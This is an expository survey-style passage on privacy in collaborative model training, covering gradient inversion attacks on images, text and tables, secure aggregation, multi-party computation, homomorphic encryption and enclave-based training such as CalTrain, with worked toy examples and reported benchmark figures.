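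In the two-pixel example, suppose a second neuron responds only to the first scan, so the server recovers that scan as (0.2, 0.7). The server has the model, so it can calculate what the scan added to the first neuron's averaged gradients: −0.05 and −0.175 for the weights and −0.25 for the bias. Subtracting these leaves 0.135 and 0.015 for the weights and 0.15 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the second scan, (0.9, 0.1). In a bigger batch, each subtraction can leave another neuron with just one unknown scan, and the server repeats the process until no such neuron remains.

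In one batch of 256 images, the cascade recovered 17 images in the first pass and 61 in total before it stalled. It recovered unusual images first, such as very dark ones, because they activate neurons that the other images don't. If this holds for medical data, patients with rare conditions would be the most exposed.

The attack works well in the setting where it was tested, but that setting is narrow. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used a two-layer network with random starting weights, a first layer in which every neuron sees every pixel, and a single training step. Networks for medical images usually begin with convolutional layers, in which each neuron sees a small patch. They report no results for such networks or for several local training steps. The attack's success also depends on the kind of data. With a server that follows the rules, it recovered under 2% of a batch of 128 handwritten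 digits but nearly all of a batch of 128 ImageNet photographs.

### New results on text

Gradients from language models leak private text for a related reason. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. When an attention layer, which relates tokens to each other, is trained on a batch of text, each column of its weight matrix's gradient is a weighted sum of the private tokens' vectors, with unknown weights.

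In DAGER, a 2024 attack, the server checks each word in the model's vocabulary to see whether its vector fits into the mixtures of word vectors in an update. This works while the batch holds fewer tokens than each vector has numbers. Beyond that, the mixtures can fill the whole space of possible vectors, and every word fits. The language model GPT-J-6B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a batch of sixteen 512-token texts, 8,192 tokens in total, exceeds the limit.

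*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovers more text by examining separate slices of the gradient, assembling candidate sentences, and choosing the small set whose gradients add up most closely to the observed one. Results are scored from 0 to 100 by how much of the original wording is recovered in order. For sixteen film reviews on GPT-J-6B, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6. SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, though with lower fidelity.

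Noise also protects less than it seemed to. Small random errors added to the gradient break DAGER's yes-or-no test, but *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces that test with a gradual search that moves guessed vectors as close as possible to the observed mixtures. On Google's Gemma-3-4B, DAGER recovered almost nothing under noise like that used for differential privacy. TIGER still recovered more than 70% of the words, ignoring order, at noise levels up to 0.001. More noise would presumably defeat TIGER but also make the model worse.

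### Fine-tuning with small matrices

Organisations that adapt a large model often freeze its weights and train only small added matrices, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The width of these matrices, called the rank, is usually between 1 and 64. The parties exchange only the updates to these matrices, so a server has much less to examine. With LoRA, DAGER's test works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank, and a couple of sentences can exceed that.

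The protection depends on the server behaving honestly. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) considers a server that supplies the base model and tampers with both it and the small matrices beforehand, so that each column of the gradient carries mainly one token. The server collects different tokens from different layers, so it can largely make up for a lower rank by using more layers.

The tampered model is useless for its official purpose, but Sami and colleagues argue that phone users would not notice, since training runs in the background, and that one round is enough to take the data. Hospitals and drug makers are better placed to detect the tampering because they can compare the base model with a published copy and inspect the small matrices. They have to do this before training on any records, because a later fall in accuracy would alert them too late to protect the data.

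The figures for the main attacks show how much depends on the batch and on the server's conduct:

| Attack | Target | Server | Small batch | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | ImageNet photographs, two-layer network | Follows the protocol | 94.7% of images at 128 | 17.5% at 256 |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | The same | Alters the first layer | 98% of images at 300 | 39.6% at 800 |
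| Li and Li | Film reviews, GPT-J-6B | Follows the protocol | Score of 89.3 at 4 | 76.4 at 16 |
| Sami and colleagues | Short texts, LoRA on a 2019 language model | Tampers with the model | 98–100% of tokens at 8 | 42–52% at 64 |

All of these figures are for a single training step between exchanges. Li and Li also tested federated averaging with several local passes and report that they still recovered substantial information.

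### Do realistic conditions stop the attacks?

The best-developed reply is *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). Five of its seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, so they have an interest in the answer, but their experiments are still a serious test. They improved the gradient-matching attack, chose images that were easy to recover, told the attacker the labels, and used batches of one image and a single step. They attacked modern image networks in their standard form.

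Of five networks trained on ImageNet, only one, Swin-T, leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced it to noise. Three systems that locate objects in pictures completely resisted reconstruction when trained in the usual way. Small design details mattered a great deal. Of two versions of the same 18-layer network, which differ in whether normalisation comes before or after the convolution, one leaked and the other did not. Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern, well-tuned image models, and that early successes relied on small or old-fashioned networks.

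This is good evidence about the setting Valadi and colleagues tested, although they used only one target image per configuration. It covers only part of the hospitals' case. They excluded attackers who have a model of what the images should look like, and a server working for three hospitals could build one from public chest scans. They also warn that common medical set-ups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones that leaked.

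Text appears easier to recover than images. A server that followed the rules recovered whole passages from the updates of models with billions of weights, even with batches of ordinary size. This is probably because a server can check a finite vocabulary word by word, but has no such list of possible images. Results on photographs therefore offer little reassurance to a bank that fine-tunes a language model on customers' letters.

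Records in tables, such as age, blood pressure and test results, are a third case. Networks for them often start with a layer in which every neuron receives every value, as the division requires. On tables of phone-sensor measurements, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's rule-following server recovered every record in batches of 64 and about half of those in batches of 128.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained a joint model on records of this kind to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the providers' local weights might contain sensitive information that a gradient attack could expose, and the project was not extended. The concern seems reasonable for that type of model, but the published attacks on tabular data assume one step per exchange, and nobody has shown that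 they would have worked on this project. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish policy has since become more favorable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

The evidence on both sides is weakest on the effect of local steps. Most attacks assume one step per update, while real parties usually take several, which should make their data harder to recover. But in 2022 researchers recovered images from updates covering several local passes, so although extra steps reduce the risk, nobody can yet say by how much for a given system. The drug makers' ten steps per exchange are closer to the single step that most attacks assume than to the hundreds that federated averaging allows.

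The 2019 property attack may still work when reconstruction fails. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that gradients may still reveal attributes of the data when no image can be reconstructed. This matters to drug makers, because even their choice of protein is secret.

Nearly all the reconstruction results assume that the server can read each party's update separately. Masking the updates prevents this by revealing only their sum to the server, but it protects small groups less well.

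## Hiding the updates with cryptography

A server that averages updates needs only their total. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the total and hides the separate updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known version, designed for Google's federated learning on phones. The protocol adds little overhead, but it protects small groups poorly. Multi-party computation (MPC) protects them well because it hides every step of the training, and the parties learn only the finished model. Its high overhead has limited it to small jobs.

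### Masks that cancel

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add up their updates for one weight, which are 3, 5 and 9. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B agree on 4, A and C on 7, and B and C on 2. Within each pair, the hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
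|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 4 + 7 | 14 |
| B | 5 | − 4 + 2 | 3 |
| C | 9 | − 7 − 2 | 0 |

The server adds 14, 3 and 0 and gets 17, which equals 3 + 5 + 9. Each mask was added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel out in the total. To weight the average by number of scans, each hospital multiplies its update by its scan count before masking it.

Masks this small would give the server hints about the updates. In the real protocol, arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, and the parties draw their masks uniformly at random from the whole range. A masked number is then equally likely to be any value in the range, whatever the update was. This only works with whole numbers, so the parties round their updates first. *DisAgg* (2026), a secure aggregation design, reports a negligible loss of accuracy from rounding when the range is at least 2³².

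An update can contain a billion numbers, and each one needs its own mask. Sending lists of masks would multiply the traffic, so each pair of hospitals agrees on one short secret by Diffie–Hellman key agreement. They start from a public number g. Hospital A picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, and hospital B picks a secret number b and publishes gᵇ. A then computes (gᵇ)ᵃ and B computes (gᵃ)ᵇ, which are the same number. The arithmetic again wraps around, at a very large prime, and nobody knows a feasible way to get this shared secret from gᵃ and gᵇ alone. Both hospitals feed the secret into the same pseudorandom generator, which stretches it into identical lists of masks.

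The server can pass the public keys along, but if it could swap in its own keys, it could pose as B when talking to A. Phones need a trusted registry of keys to prevent this. Three hospitals can exchange keys when they sign their contract.

### When a party drops out

Suppose hospital C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks. The server has 14 from A and 3 from B, which add up to 17, but the correct total for A and B is 8. The other 9 comes from the masks that A and B share with C, which no longer cancel.

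The server could ask A and B for those masks, but one of them might also drop out before replying. So each hospital splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives one to each participant. Bonawitz and colleagues use a method invented by Adi Shamir. To split the key 5 so that any two shares recover it, hospital C picks a random slope, say 2, and draws the line 5 + 2x. The shares are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. Any two shares determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the key. One share gives no information about the key, because a line through a single point can have any height at x = 0. If recovery should need more shares, a curve replaces the line. With enough shares, the server rebuilds C's key, works out the masks 7 and 2, and subtracts them.

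This repair can expose C's update. If C was only slow, its number, 0, may arrive after the server has rebuilt the masks. The server can then add back 7 and 2 to get C's update, 9. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each hospital add a second, private mask, say 6 for C, and distribute shares of that mask too. The server may collect shares of a hospital's key if the hospital dropped out, or shares of its private mask if it stayed. An honest hospital never gives the server both kinds of share for the same participant. If the server falsely claims that C dropped out, it gets 9 + 6 = 15 and cannot separate C's update from the private mask.

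A lying server could still tell A that C had dropped out and tell B that C had not. Requiring enough shares to recover each secret protects C's update from this attack. Say n parties take part, c of them collude with the server, and recovering a secret takes t shares. The honest parties each give the server one kind of share and the colluders give it both, so it gets n + c shares in all. It needs 2t shares to recover both of C's secrets, so the update is safe as long as 2t > n + c. With three hospitals, one of them colluding, t has to be 3, and then no hospital can drop out.

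The condition can be looser if the server follows the rules. *LightSecAgg* (2021) requires N − D > T, meaning that the number of users minus the number of dropouts must exceed the number of colluders. Its worked example, with three users, one dropout and one colluder, meets this condition. But the total then covers only two updates, and the colluder knows one of them, so the colluder and the server can together work out the other.

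Organisations can avoid much of this complexity. *FederBoost* (2020), a system for training decision trees jointly, uses a much simpler protocol because it assumes that large organisations will not drop out partway through. That seems a fair assumption for hospitals, which can agree on new masks and repeat the round if a link fails.

Secure aggregation adds little computing time to training. With 500 simulated phones and 100,000 numbers each, Bonawitz and colleagues measured under a second of computing per phone and two seconds on the server, though the server needed 62 seconds when a tenth of the phones dropped out. Nearly all of that time is spent generating masks. Masking also increases traffic, because each number must be sent with enough digits to hold the total. By their formula, five companies that each sent a billion 16-bit numbers, or two gigabytes, about the size of the OpenFold3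 updates, would send 19% more data with masks than without. With a range of 2³², which *DisAgg* calls a standard choice, the traffic would double.

### What the total gives away

The masks hide everything except the total, but participants can subtract their own updates from it. With two hospitals, each can work out the other's update, and with three, A and B can together work out C's, as 17 − 3 − 5 = 9. Any n − 1 of n participants can do the same, and better masks cannot prevent it, because the colluders need only the correct total and their own updates.

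Bonawitz and colleagues prove that users learn nothing about each other's updates, however many of them collude, provided that the server is honest and keeps the total to itself. Ordinary federated learning reveals the total, because any participant can subtract one version of the joint model from the next. If there are only two participants, each can then subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. The masks are still useful to two hospitals that distrust the cloud company running the server, since the company has no update of its own to subtract.

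Even an observer who cannot isolate one user's update by subtraction can still learn something from the total. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives an upper limit on how much information about one user's data the total can reveal. When each user sends a single gradient, the limit falls linearly as the number of users grows, because each user's randomly chosen records act as noise that hides the others' data. The limit is therefore tighter for a thousand phones than for three hospitals, where it is near its loosest.

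The limit also describes only average leakage. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out that this gives no assurance in unlikely cases. A patient with a rare condition is one such case, and the cascading attack on batches of images recovered unusual pictures first.

A malicious server can go further by choosing the model that the parties train. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes such an attack, which recovers the inputs of a classification model exactly, whatever the batch size. According to the paper, secure aggregation would not stop it. The server still gets an average over all the parties' records, and with enough rounds it could extract every record, though it might not know which party each came from. If the parties are three hospitals that each use a different make of scanner, the server may be able to work that out too.

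The only robust defence the paper offers is for each party to add noise to its update, which lowers accuracy. Secure aggregation can reduce that loss. Because nobody sees the separate updates, only the total has to be noisy enough, so the parties can share the noise between them. If the total needs noise with a spread of σ, each of n parties adds noise with a spread of σ/√n. With a hundred parties, each adds a tenth of σ. With three, each adds 58% of σ, so the reduction is small, and two colluding hospitals could subtract their own noise, leaving C protected only by its own 58%.

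### A server that sends different models

Secure aggregation assumes that everyone is training the same model. Dario Pasquini and colleagues showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) that a server can break this assumption to recover one participant's update. Suppose it sends C the real model, and sends A and B a doctored one in which every neuron outputs zero for any scan. These neurons contribute nothing to the gradient, so A's and B's updates are 0. All three mask their updates as usual, and the server receives 0 + 4 + 7 = 11 from A, 0 − 4 + 2 = −2 from B, and 9 − 7 − 2 = 0 from C. The masks cancel in the total, leaving 9, which is C's update.

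The attack works however many parties there are, so a large group is no protection. It also tells the server whose update it has.

The remedy is easy for a few organisations. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends that the parties verify that they all hold the same model. Each hospital can compute a short fingerprint of the model file and compare it with the others over a channel the server does not control. The hospitals can also mix the fingerprint into the secrets that generate their masks, so that if their models differ, the masks do not cancel and the server gets noise. Fingerprints do not help if the server sends the same doctored model to everyone, so the hospitals also need to inspect the model itself.

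### Training on secret shares

MPC avoids these problems by never revealing a total during training. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the data owners split their records into shares and send them to a few servers, which train on the shares. Two or three hospitals could run the servers themselves.

The simplest way to split a number is to choose parts that add up to it. Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 100. To share 7 between two servers, a hospital gives the first a random number, 62, and the second 45, since 62 + 45 = 107, which wraps to 7. Each server sees only a random number.

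The servers can then add two secrets without exchanging messages. If they hold 5 as 31 and 74, each adds its own two shares, giving 93 and 119, which wraps to 19. Together, 93 and 19 make 112, which wraps to 12, the sum of 7 and 5. The servers can multiply a secret by a public number in the same way.

Multiplying two secrets is harder, because the result includes the first server's share of one number times the second server's share of the other. The usual solution uses a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. To multiply x = 7 by y = 5, the servers do the following:

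1. Before training, they receive shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. Say these are 3, 2 and 6. Neither server knows any of the three.
2. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. They exchange the results and learn that x − a = 4 and y − b = 3. Since a and b are random, this tells them nothing about x and y.
3. They compute shares of c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b), which is 6 + 8 + 9 + 12 = 35.

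The third step needs only additions and multiplications by numbers that both servers now know, so each server can do its part alone. The second step needs a message in each direction, and every multiplication uses up a fresh triple. The servers can batch the messages for many multiplications, but only if no multiplication depends on another's result, so a deep network needs many rounds of messages.

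Neural networks also need operations other than multiplication, such as turning negative numbers into zero. To find out whether a shared number is negative, the servers convert it into shares of its binary digits and run a small logic circuit on them, which takes several more rounds of messages. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the traffic from a step of adapting a language model with standard MPC tools. Matrix products, most of which involved public weights, caused 9% of it, and three non-linear functions caused almost all the rest.

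### When a party cheats

Most MPC training systems assume honest-but-curious parties. In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) tested a common defence of this assumption and found it weak. The defence is that companies have reputations to protect, and that anyone who tampered with the training would ruin the model and get caught.

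In nearly all of these protocols, a cheating server can add a number of its choice to the result of a multiplication, even though it can't see the result. A comparison ends in a single bit, so adding 1 to that bit flips the answer. Adding a huge number to a neuron's input forces the neuron on, and subtracting one forces it off. Jagielski and colleagues combined such changes to shift, cancel or enlarge chosen gradients. This let them plant errors, make the model less fair, or make it leak exact training records, with almost no risk of detection. They simulated the attacks on unencrypted data, but the results should carry over because the attacks use nothing that the encryption hides.

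Stopping this requires a stronger kind of protocol, of which SPDZ is the best known. In SPDZ, the servers hold shares of a secret key, and each shared number has a shared tag equal to the number times the key. If the key is 4, the tag of 7 is 28. A server that cheats by raising the 7 by 10 must also raise the tag by 40, which it cannot do without knowing the key, and real keys are far too long to guess. The servers check the tags before they accept a result. This kind of security takes much more work, because the servers must carry a tag for each number through the calculation and also protect the making of the triples.

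### Helen: training among rivals

Zheng, Popa and colleagues (2019) built *Helen*, a system for "coopetitive learning", their term for learning among organisations that cooperate and compete at once. They had heard from two large North American banks that wanted to detect money laundering together, since criminals move money between banks, but would not trust competitors to behave well. A healthcare provider wanted to predict flu outbreaks from the data of seven medical organisations.

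Helen protects each party even if all the others are malicious and working together. It trained a linear model in under three hours for four parties with 100,000 records each and 90 features per record. Zheng and colleagues estimated that stochastic gradient descent inside SPDZ, which they tried first, would take three months for the same task.

The method is fast because it keeps individual records out of the cryptography. Each party reduces its data to small summaries, chiefly a table with one row and one column per feature. With 90 features, the table has 8,100 entries, whether the party holds a thousand records or a million. The party encrypts its summaries, sends them to the others, and proves that it knows the encrypted values and that they are consistent with one another. Training takes ten rounds. In each round, every party uses its own summaries to improve the encrypted model and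 proves that it did the calculation correctly, and then all parties merge the results inside SPDZ. All parties must take part to decrypt the final model.

On the task of predicting songs' release years, Helen was nine times as fast as the obvious approach with 1,000 records per party and 911 times as fast with 100,000. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated most of the slower system's times because it was too big to run. Helen's errors matched those of ordinary training on pooled data.

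The summaries also limit Helen to linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The best linear model depends on the records only through these summaries. A neural network's gradient depends on each record in a new way after every step, so no fixed summary is enough, and the lung scans would need a different system.

Helen also does not stop a party from supplying false data, although the party must then use that data throughout training. A party can halt the training by refusing to continue, and malicious parties may be able to see the final model and withhold it from the others. Zheng and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol can rule this out when most parties may be malicious. They suggest legal penalties, since Helen makes the culprit easy to identify. A contract with such penalties matters as much as the cryptography, because a rival drug maker that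 kept the only copy of the model would receive the whole reward.

### How fast it is now

Neural networks are feasible under MPC only at a small scale. According to *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025), CrypTen was the only released library known to train neural networks securely among any number of parties, and it assumes that the parties are honest but curious. The paper used CrypTen to train a network with 401 weights and still describes the training time as significant.

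Two parties can do much more if they change only a small part of a model that is already public. The system by Xie and colleagues freezes RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million weights, and trains only small matrices added to its last eight layers, about 131,000 weights in total. The data owner runs the earlier layers on its own texts without cryptography, since it already has the texts and those layers are public. The rest of the training is done on secret shares.

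Training on 32 film reviews for 150 steps took 2.5 hours over a fast local network, and each party exchanged 3.9 terabytes. Over a slower link, like one between cities, it took nearly 28 hours. Without protection, 150 such steps take about a minute on one of the same processors. Longer texts required more data and time. Customer reviews averaging 100 tokens took 20.5 terabytes and, over the slower link, more than five days.

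Accuracy on the film reviews was 86.4%, against 86.7% for the same training without cryptography. The servers store fractions as whole numbers and must round after each multiplication, and the quick way of rounding occasionally gives a wildly wrong result. Xie and colleagues detect the damaged steps by their huge gradients and discard them without either party learning which ones they were. They dropped about a tenth of the steps on the film reviews and half on the customer reviews. In a test on another task without this fix, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.

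These figures rest on the favourable assumptions that both parties follow the protocol and that a trusted outsider supplies the triples. They also assume that one party owns all the data and the other receives the model, whereas the hospitals all own data and all want the model. The design should extend to the hospitals, since each could run the frozen layers on its own records, but more parties would add traffic.

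Earlier systems saved time by doing less inside the cryptography. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) tries out many candidate adjustments instead of computing gradients. On a slow network this cut the time for an update from about two hours to three and a half minutes, but the system reveals the model's scores to the data owner. Xie and colleagues studied a system that reveals more detailed intermediate results. They showed that a data owner could use one batch of 32 texts to build a copy of the secret matrices that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. A rival that can copy the model early has little reason to stay until training ends.

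Homomorphic encryption is the main alternative to secret sharing. It lets one computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the parties exchange far fewer messages but do far more computing. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a small network on 4,800 encrypted images of handwritten digits in 49 minutes. It reached 90.35% accuracy, almost the same as the same network trained without encryption. In Shokri and Shmatikov's experiments, a party training alone on 600 digits reached 93.16% with a better network. Encryption barely affects accuracy at this size, but being limited to tiny networks can lower accuracy more than pooling data raises it.

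Homomorphic encryption is still too slow for larger models. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) estimates how long it would take to adapt Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model by current standards, under this encryption. The estimate uses the speed of an earlier system, which took about 14 seconds per text per layer. At that rate, one pass over 8,551 texts through Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers would take 39 days, and the model's layers are probably slower than that. The paper calls this prohibitive.

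### Choosing between the two

The table compares the methods for a small group, using the best-documented systems.

| | Secure aggregation | MPC training |
|---|---|---|
| What each party sees | Every version of the joint model, and so every total | Shares that look random, then the finished model |
| Colluders tolerated | At most n − 2 other parties; n − 1 can work out the last party's update | All but one, even if malicious, in Helen; one of two, if it follows the rules, in the system by Xie and colleagues |
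| Extra cost | Between about a fifth more traffic and double; seconds of computing | 3.9 terabytes per party for 150 small steps |
| Model sizes reached | Cost estimates up to 16.8 million numbers; grows in step with the update | 90 features in a linear model; 131,000 trained weights on top of a frozen language model |

If n − 2 of the n parties collude, secure aggregation still hides which of the other two contributed what, but the colluders learn the sum of those two updates and can attack it.

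Hospitals that trust each other but not their cloud company can use secure aggregation, as long as they compare model fingerprints. It does little for rivals that fear each other. They can use MPC, but at present it is practical only for a linear model or a small adjustment to a public one. Neither method checks the quality of the hidden data, and a party could double its update without the server noticing. Proofs about hidden inputs can catch some of these problems, but they require extra computation.

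Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, conclude that the overheads of MPC and homomorphic encryption restrict both to small datasets and models. Although they built a competing system on protected hardware, figures from 2025 and 2026 still support their conclusion for neural networks. By comparison, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured a slowdown of about 10 to 13% when training a model of some 41 billion weights on eight protected processors, an option for parties willing to trust the chip.

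## Pooling encrypted data inside protected hardware

Secure aggregation shows every party the running total, and MPC is too slow for most neural networks. An enclave avoids both problems by running an ordinary training program on the pooled records while the processor stops the machine's owner from looking inside it. But the parties have to trust the company that made the processor and, as three attacks published in 2025 showed, anyone with physical access to the machine.

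### How an enclave proves what it is running

An operating system can normally read the memory of every program, and on a rented cloud machine the provider's software can read the operating system's memory too. An enclave blocks this access. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that it never gives to the operating system or the provider, and decrypts the data only inside the chip. Intel's first version, SGX, protects a single program. Newer versions, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run in it with few changes.

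Hospital C cannot look inside a chip in somebody else's data centre, so it relies on attestation, which typically works like this:

1. As the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the code it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. Hospital C sends the enclave a fresh random number.
3. The machine signs the hash and the random number with a key that the chip maker has certified.
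4. Hospital C checks the certificate and the random number, which rules out a replay of an old answer. It then compares the hash with that of the program the hospitals agreed on.
5. If everything matches, hospital C sends its decryption key over a channel that ends inside the enclave.

The hash identifies the program, but someone still has to read the program and confirm that it doesn't copy the scans somewhere else.

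### CalTrain's training stage

In 2016, Olga Ohrimenko and colleagues proposed joint training inside SGX. They rewrote the learning algorithms so that the order of memory accesses did not depend on the data, because an operator can often see which addresses a program uses even when it cannot read their contents. Two years later, Gu and colleagues, most of them at IBM, built CalTrain for deeper networks. It keeps a fingerprint of every training record to help trace faults afterwards.

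For the three hospitals, CalTrain's training stage would go like this:

1. The hospitals agree on the network, the training program and its settings.
2. Each hospital encrypts its scans with its own key and uploads them, with the labels left readable.
3. Each hospital checks the enclave by attestation and sends it the key.
4. The enclave checks the authentication tag on the encrypted data, a code that only a holder of the key could have produced. It discards anything that someone altered on the way or that came from an unregistered source.
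5. The enclave decrypts the scans and shuffles all three hospitals' scans together into batches. It also rotates, flips and distorts them at random, a standard way to add variety.
6. Training runs on these batches.

Once the hospitals have sent their data and keys, they cannot interfere with the training. Gu and colleagues argue that this defeats the 2017 generator attack, in which a malicious participant kept sending fake examples and learned from the victim's corrections.

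Pooling the scans also allows checks that are difficult in federated learning. The agreed program could look for duplicates across hospitals or compare the brightness of hospital C's scans with the others'. Chen and colleagues note that enclaves can check whether a dataset is trustworthy and useful without revealing it.

### How much of the network to enclose

The SGX chips of 2018 had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, and programs inside the enclave could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most neural-network training. Gu and colleagues therefore split the network, keeping the first few layers in the enclave with the scans and running the rest outside on ordinary hardware.

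In each training step, the enclave runs a batch through the front part of the network and sends the outputs to the back part, outside the enclave. The back part computes the predictions, compares them with the labels and calculates how the front part's outputs should change to reduce the error. It sends these corrections into the enclave, which uses them to update the front part's weights.

The operator sees the output of the network's enclosed front part for every scan. The early layers of an image network produce filtered versions of the picture that pick out edges or textures, and some of these still look like the original. Enclosing more layers hides more of the original but slows training.

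To choose the split, Gu and colleagues show each filtered picture to a separate network that has already learned to recognise images. If it recognises the same thing as in the original, the filtered picture has given the content away. They measure the difference between the two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) · ln(P(k) / Q(k))

Here P(k) is the probability the checking network gives category k for the original picture, and Q(k) is the probability for the filtered one. The divergence is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they differ. For comparison, Gu and colleagues compute the divergence between P and a blind guess that gives every category equal probability. A layer's outputs are safe to release if even the most revealing one has a divergence at least as high as that of the blind guess.

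Suppose the checking network has three categories and rates a photograph as 0.8 cat, 0.1 dog and 0.1 ship. It rates a filtered picture from an early layer as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a divergence of 0.04. That is well below the 0.46 for a blind guess, so the filtered picture still shows a cat. The network rates a picture from a deeper layer as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Its divergence of 1.40 is above 0.46, so it passes.

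Gu and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, with an 18-layer network. After each of twelve passes through the training data, the lowest divergence for the first three layers was close to zero. Beyond the fourth layer, the divergence was at least as high as for a blind guess, so they concluded that the enclave should hold four layers.

The right split can change as the weights change, so after each pass the participants can download the half-trained model, run the test on their own data and agree on a new split.

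The test is weak evidence of safety because it shows only that one recognition network can no longer recognize the pictures. An attacker could train a network specifically to reverse the front part. Attackers have already recovered photographs from gradients, which also look like noise. Gu and colleagues' main defence is that the operator never has the front part and so cannot work out how to reverse it.

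### Accuracy and speed

On CIFAR-10, a 10-layer network trained in CalTrain reached 77% accuracy and an 18-layer network reached 83%, the same as without protection. This is expected because the enclave does the same arithmetic as an ordinary processor. These runs enclosed only two layers, fewer than later recommended based on the test results, but the split should not affect accuracy.

Training the 18-layer network took 6% longer with two convolutional layers in the enclave and 22% longer with all ten. It took 8.1% longer with the recommended split, which puts three convolutional layers and one layer that shrinks the image in the enclave. Gu and colleagues suspect that training slows because a compiler optimization for floating-point arithmetic has no effect inside the enclave.

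These percentages come from a single desktop processor, which is slow for this work with or without an enclave. On that machine, enclosing every convolutional layer at 22% overhead looks better than splitting the network, since little or nothing would leave the enclave. Splitting makes more sense when the back part can run on a GPU, but the front part, still on the slow processor, would then probably limit the overall speed. Gu and colleagues suggest freezing the early layers once they have settled, which would help.

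### What CalTrain takes for granted

The labels travel unencrypted because the back part of the network needs them to calculate the loss. This reveals the hospitals' diagnoses, and it could also reveal the data that drug makers want to keep secret. When a company trains a model to predict the structure of a protein with a drug bound to it, the label is that secret structure.

Gu and colleagues also exclude side-channel leaks, assuming that Intel has fixed the known flaws and that someone has checked the enclave's code for such leaks. Ohrimenko and colleagues had set out to prevent leaks through memory access, so CalTrain protects less than their earlier system in this respect.

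The prototype also skips attestation. Because of Intel's licensing rules for enclaves, Gu and colleagues assumed that the participants had already completed it. This is a small gap, since attestation works in other systems, but the experiments test only the training.

Nothing protects the back part from tampering. An operator that departs from the protocol could change the back part's weights or send false corrections into the enclave, and so influence what the front part learns to output.

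### One participant and the operator

The most serious weakness comes from the reward. When training ends, each hospital receives the whole model, with the front part encrypted under that hospital's own key. To use the model, the hospital has to decrypt the front part, and it then holds an unencrypted copy, which the operator must not have.

Suppose hospital A passes the decrypted front part to the cloud company, which has kept the front part's outputs from the last pass through the data. The company can start with a random image and adjust it until the front part produces the output it recorded:

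minimise ‖F(x′) − r‖²

F is the front part, r is the recorded output for one of hospital C's scans, and x′ is the company's guess at that scan. The gradient-matching attack works the same way, but this one is easier because each recorded output belongs to a single scan, while a gradient usually blends a whole batch. The front part will have changed a little during the last pass, so the match will be imperfect, but the early layers of an image network keep most of the picture.

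Gu and colleagues expect participants not to share the whole model with the operator, because doing so would expose their own data too. This is a good reason for hospital A, which has 5,000 scans in the pool, but a weak one for a party that contributed a few worthless records to get in. A thief who broke into an honest participant's computers and copied the front part would not care whose scans were exposed. The three hospitals would have to guard their three copies of the front part for as long as the operator might keep its recordings.

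The half-trained models can also leak information, because each participant can compare the model after one pass with the model after the next, much as the 2019 property attack compared successive versions of a joint model. A whole pass mixes far more records than a single update does, so each comparison should reveal less.

### Putting the whole network inside

Gu and colleagues expected chip makers to build enclaves into the hardware that does the training, and Nvidia has since done so in its H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs. The whole network can now run inside an enclave, so the operator cannot record any layer's outputs, and the labels can stay encrypted. This prevents the collusion attack on CalTrain's split, although every party still receives the finished model.

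*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU joins the protected area. The confidential virtual machine on the main processor sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report on its state. The signing key traces back to an identity built into the GPU. The virtual machine checks the signature and compares the report with reference values that Nvidia publishes. After that, all data sent between the two chips is encrypted.

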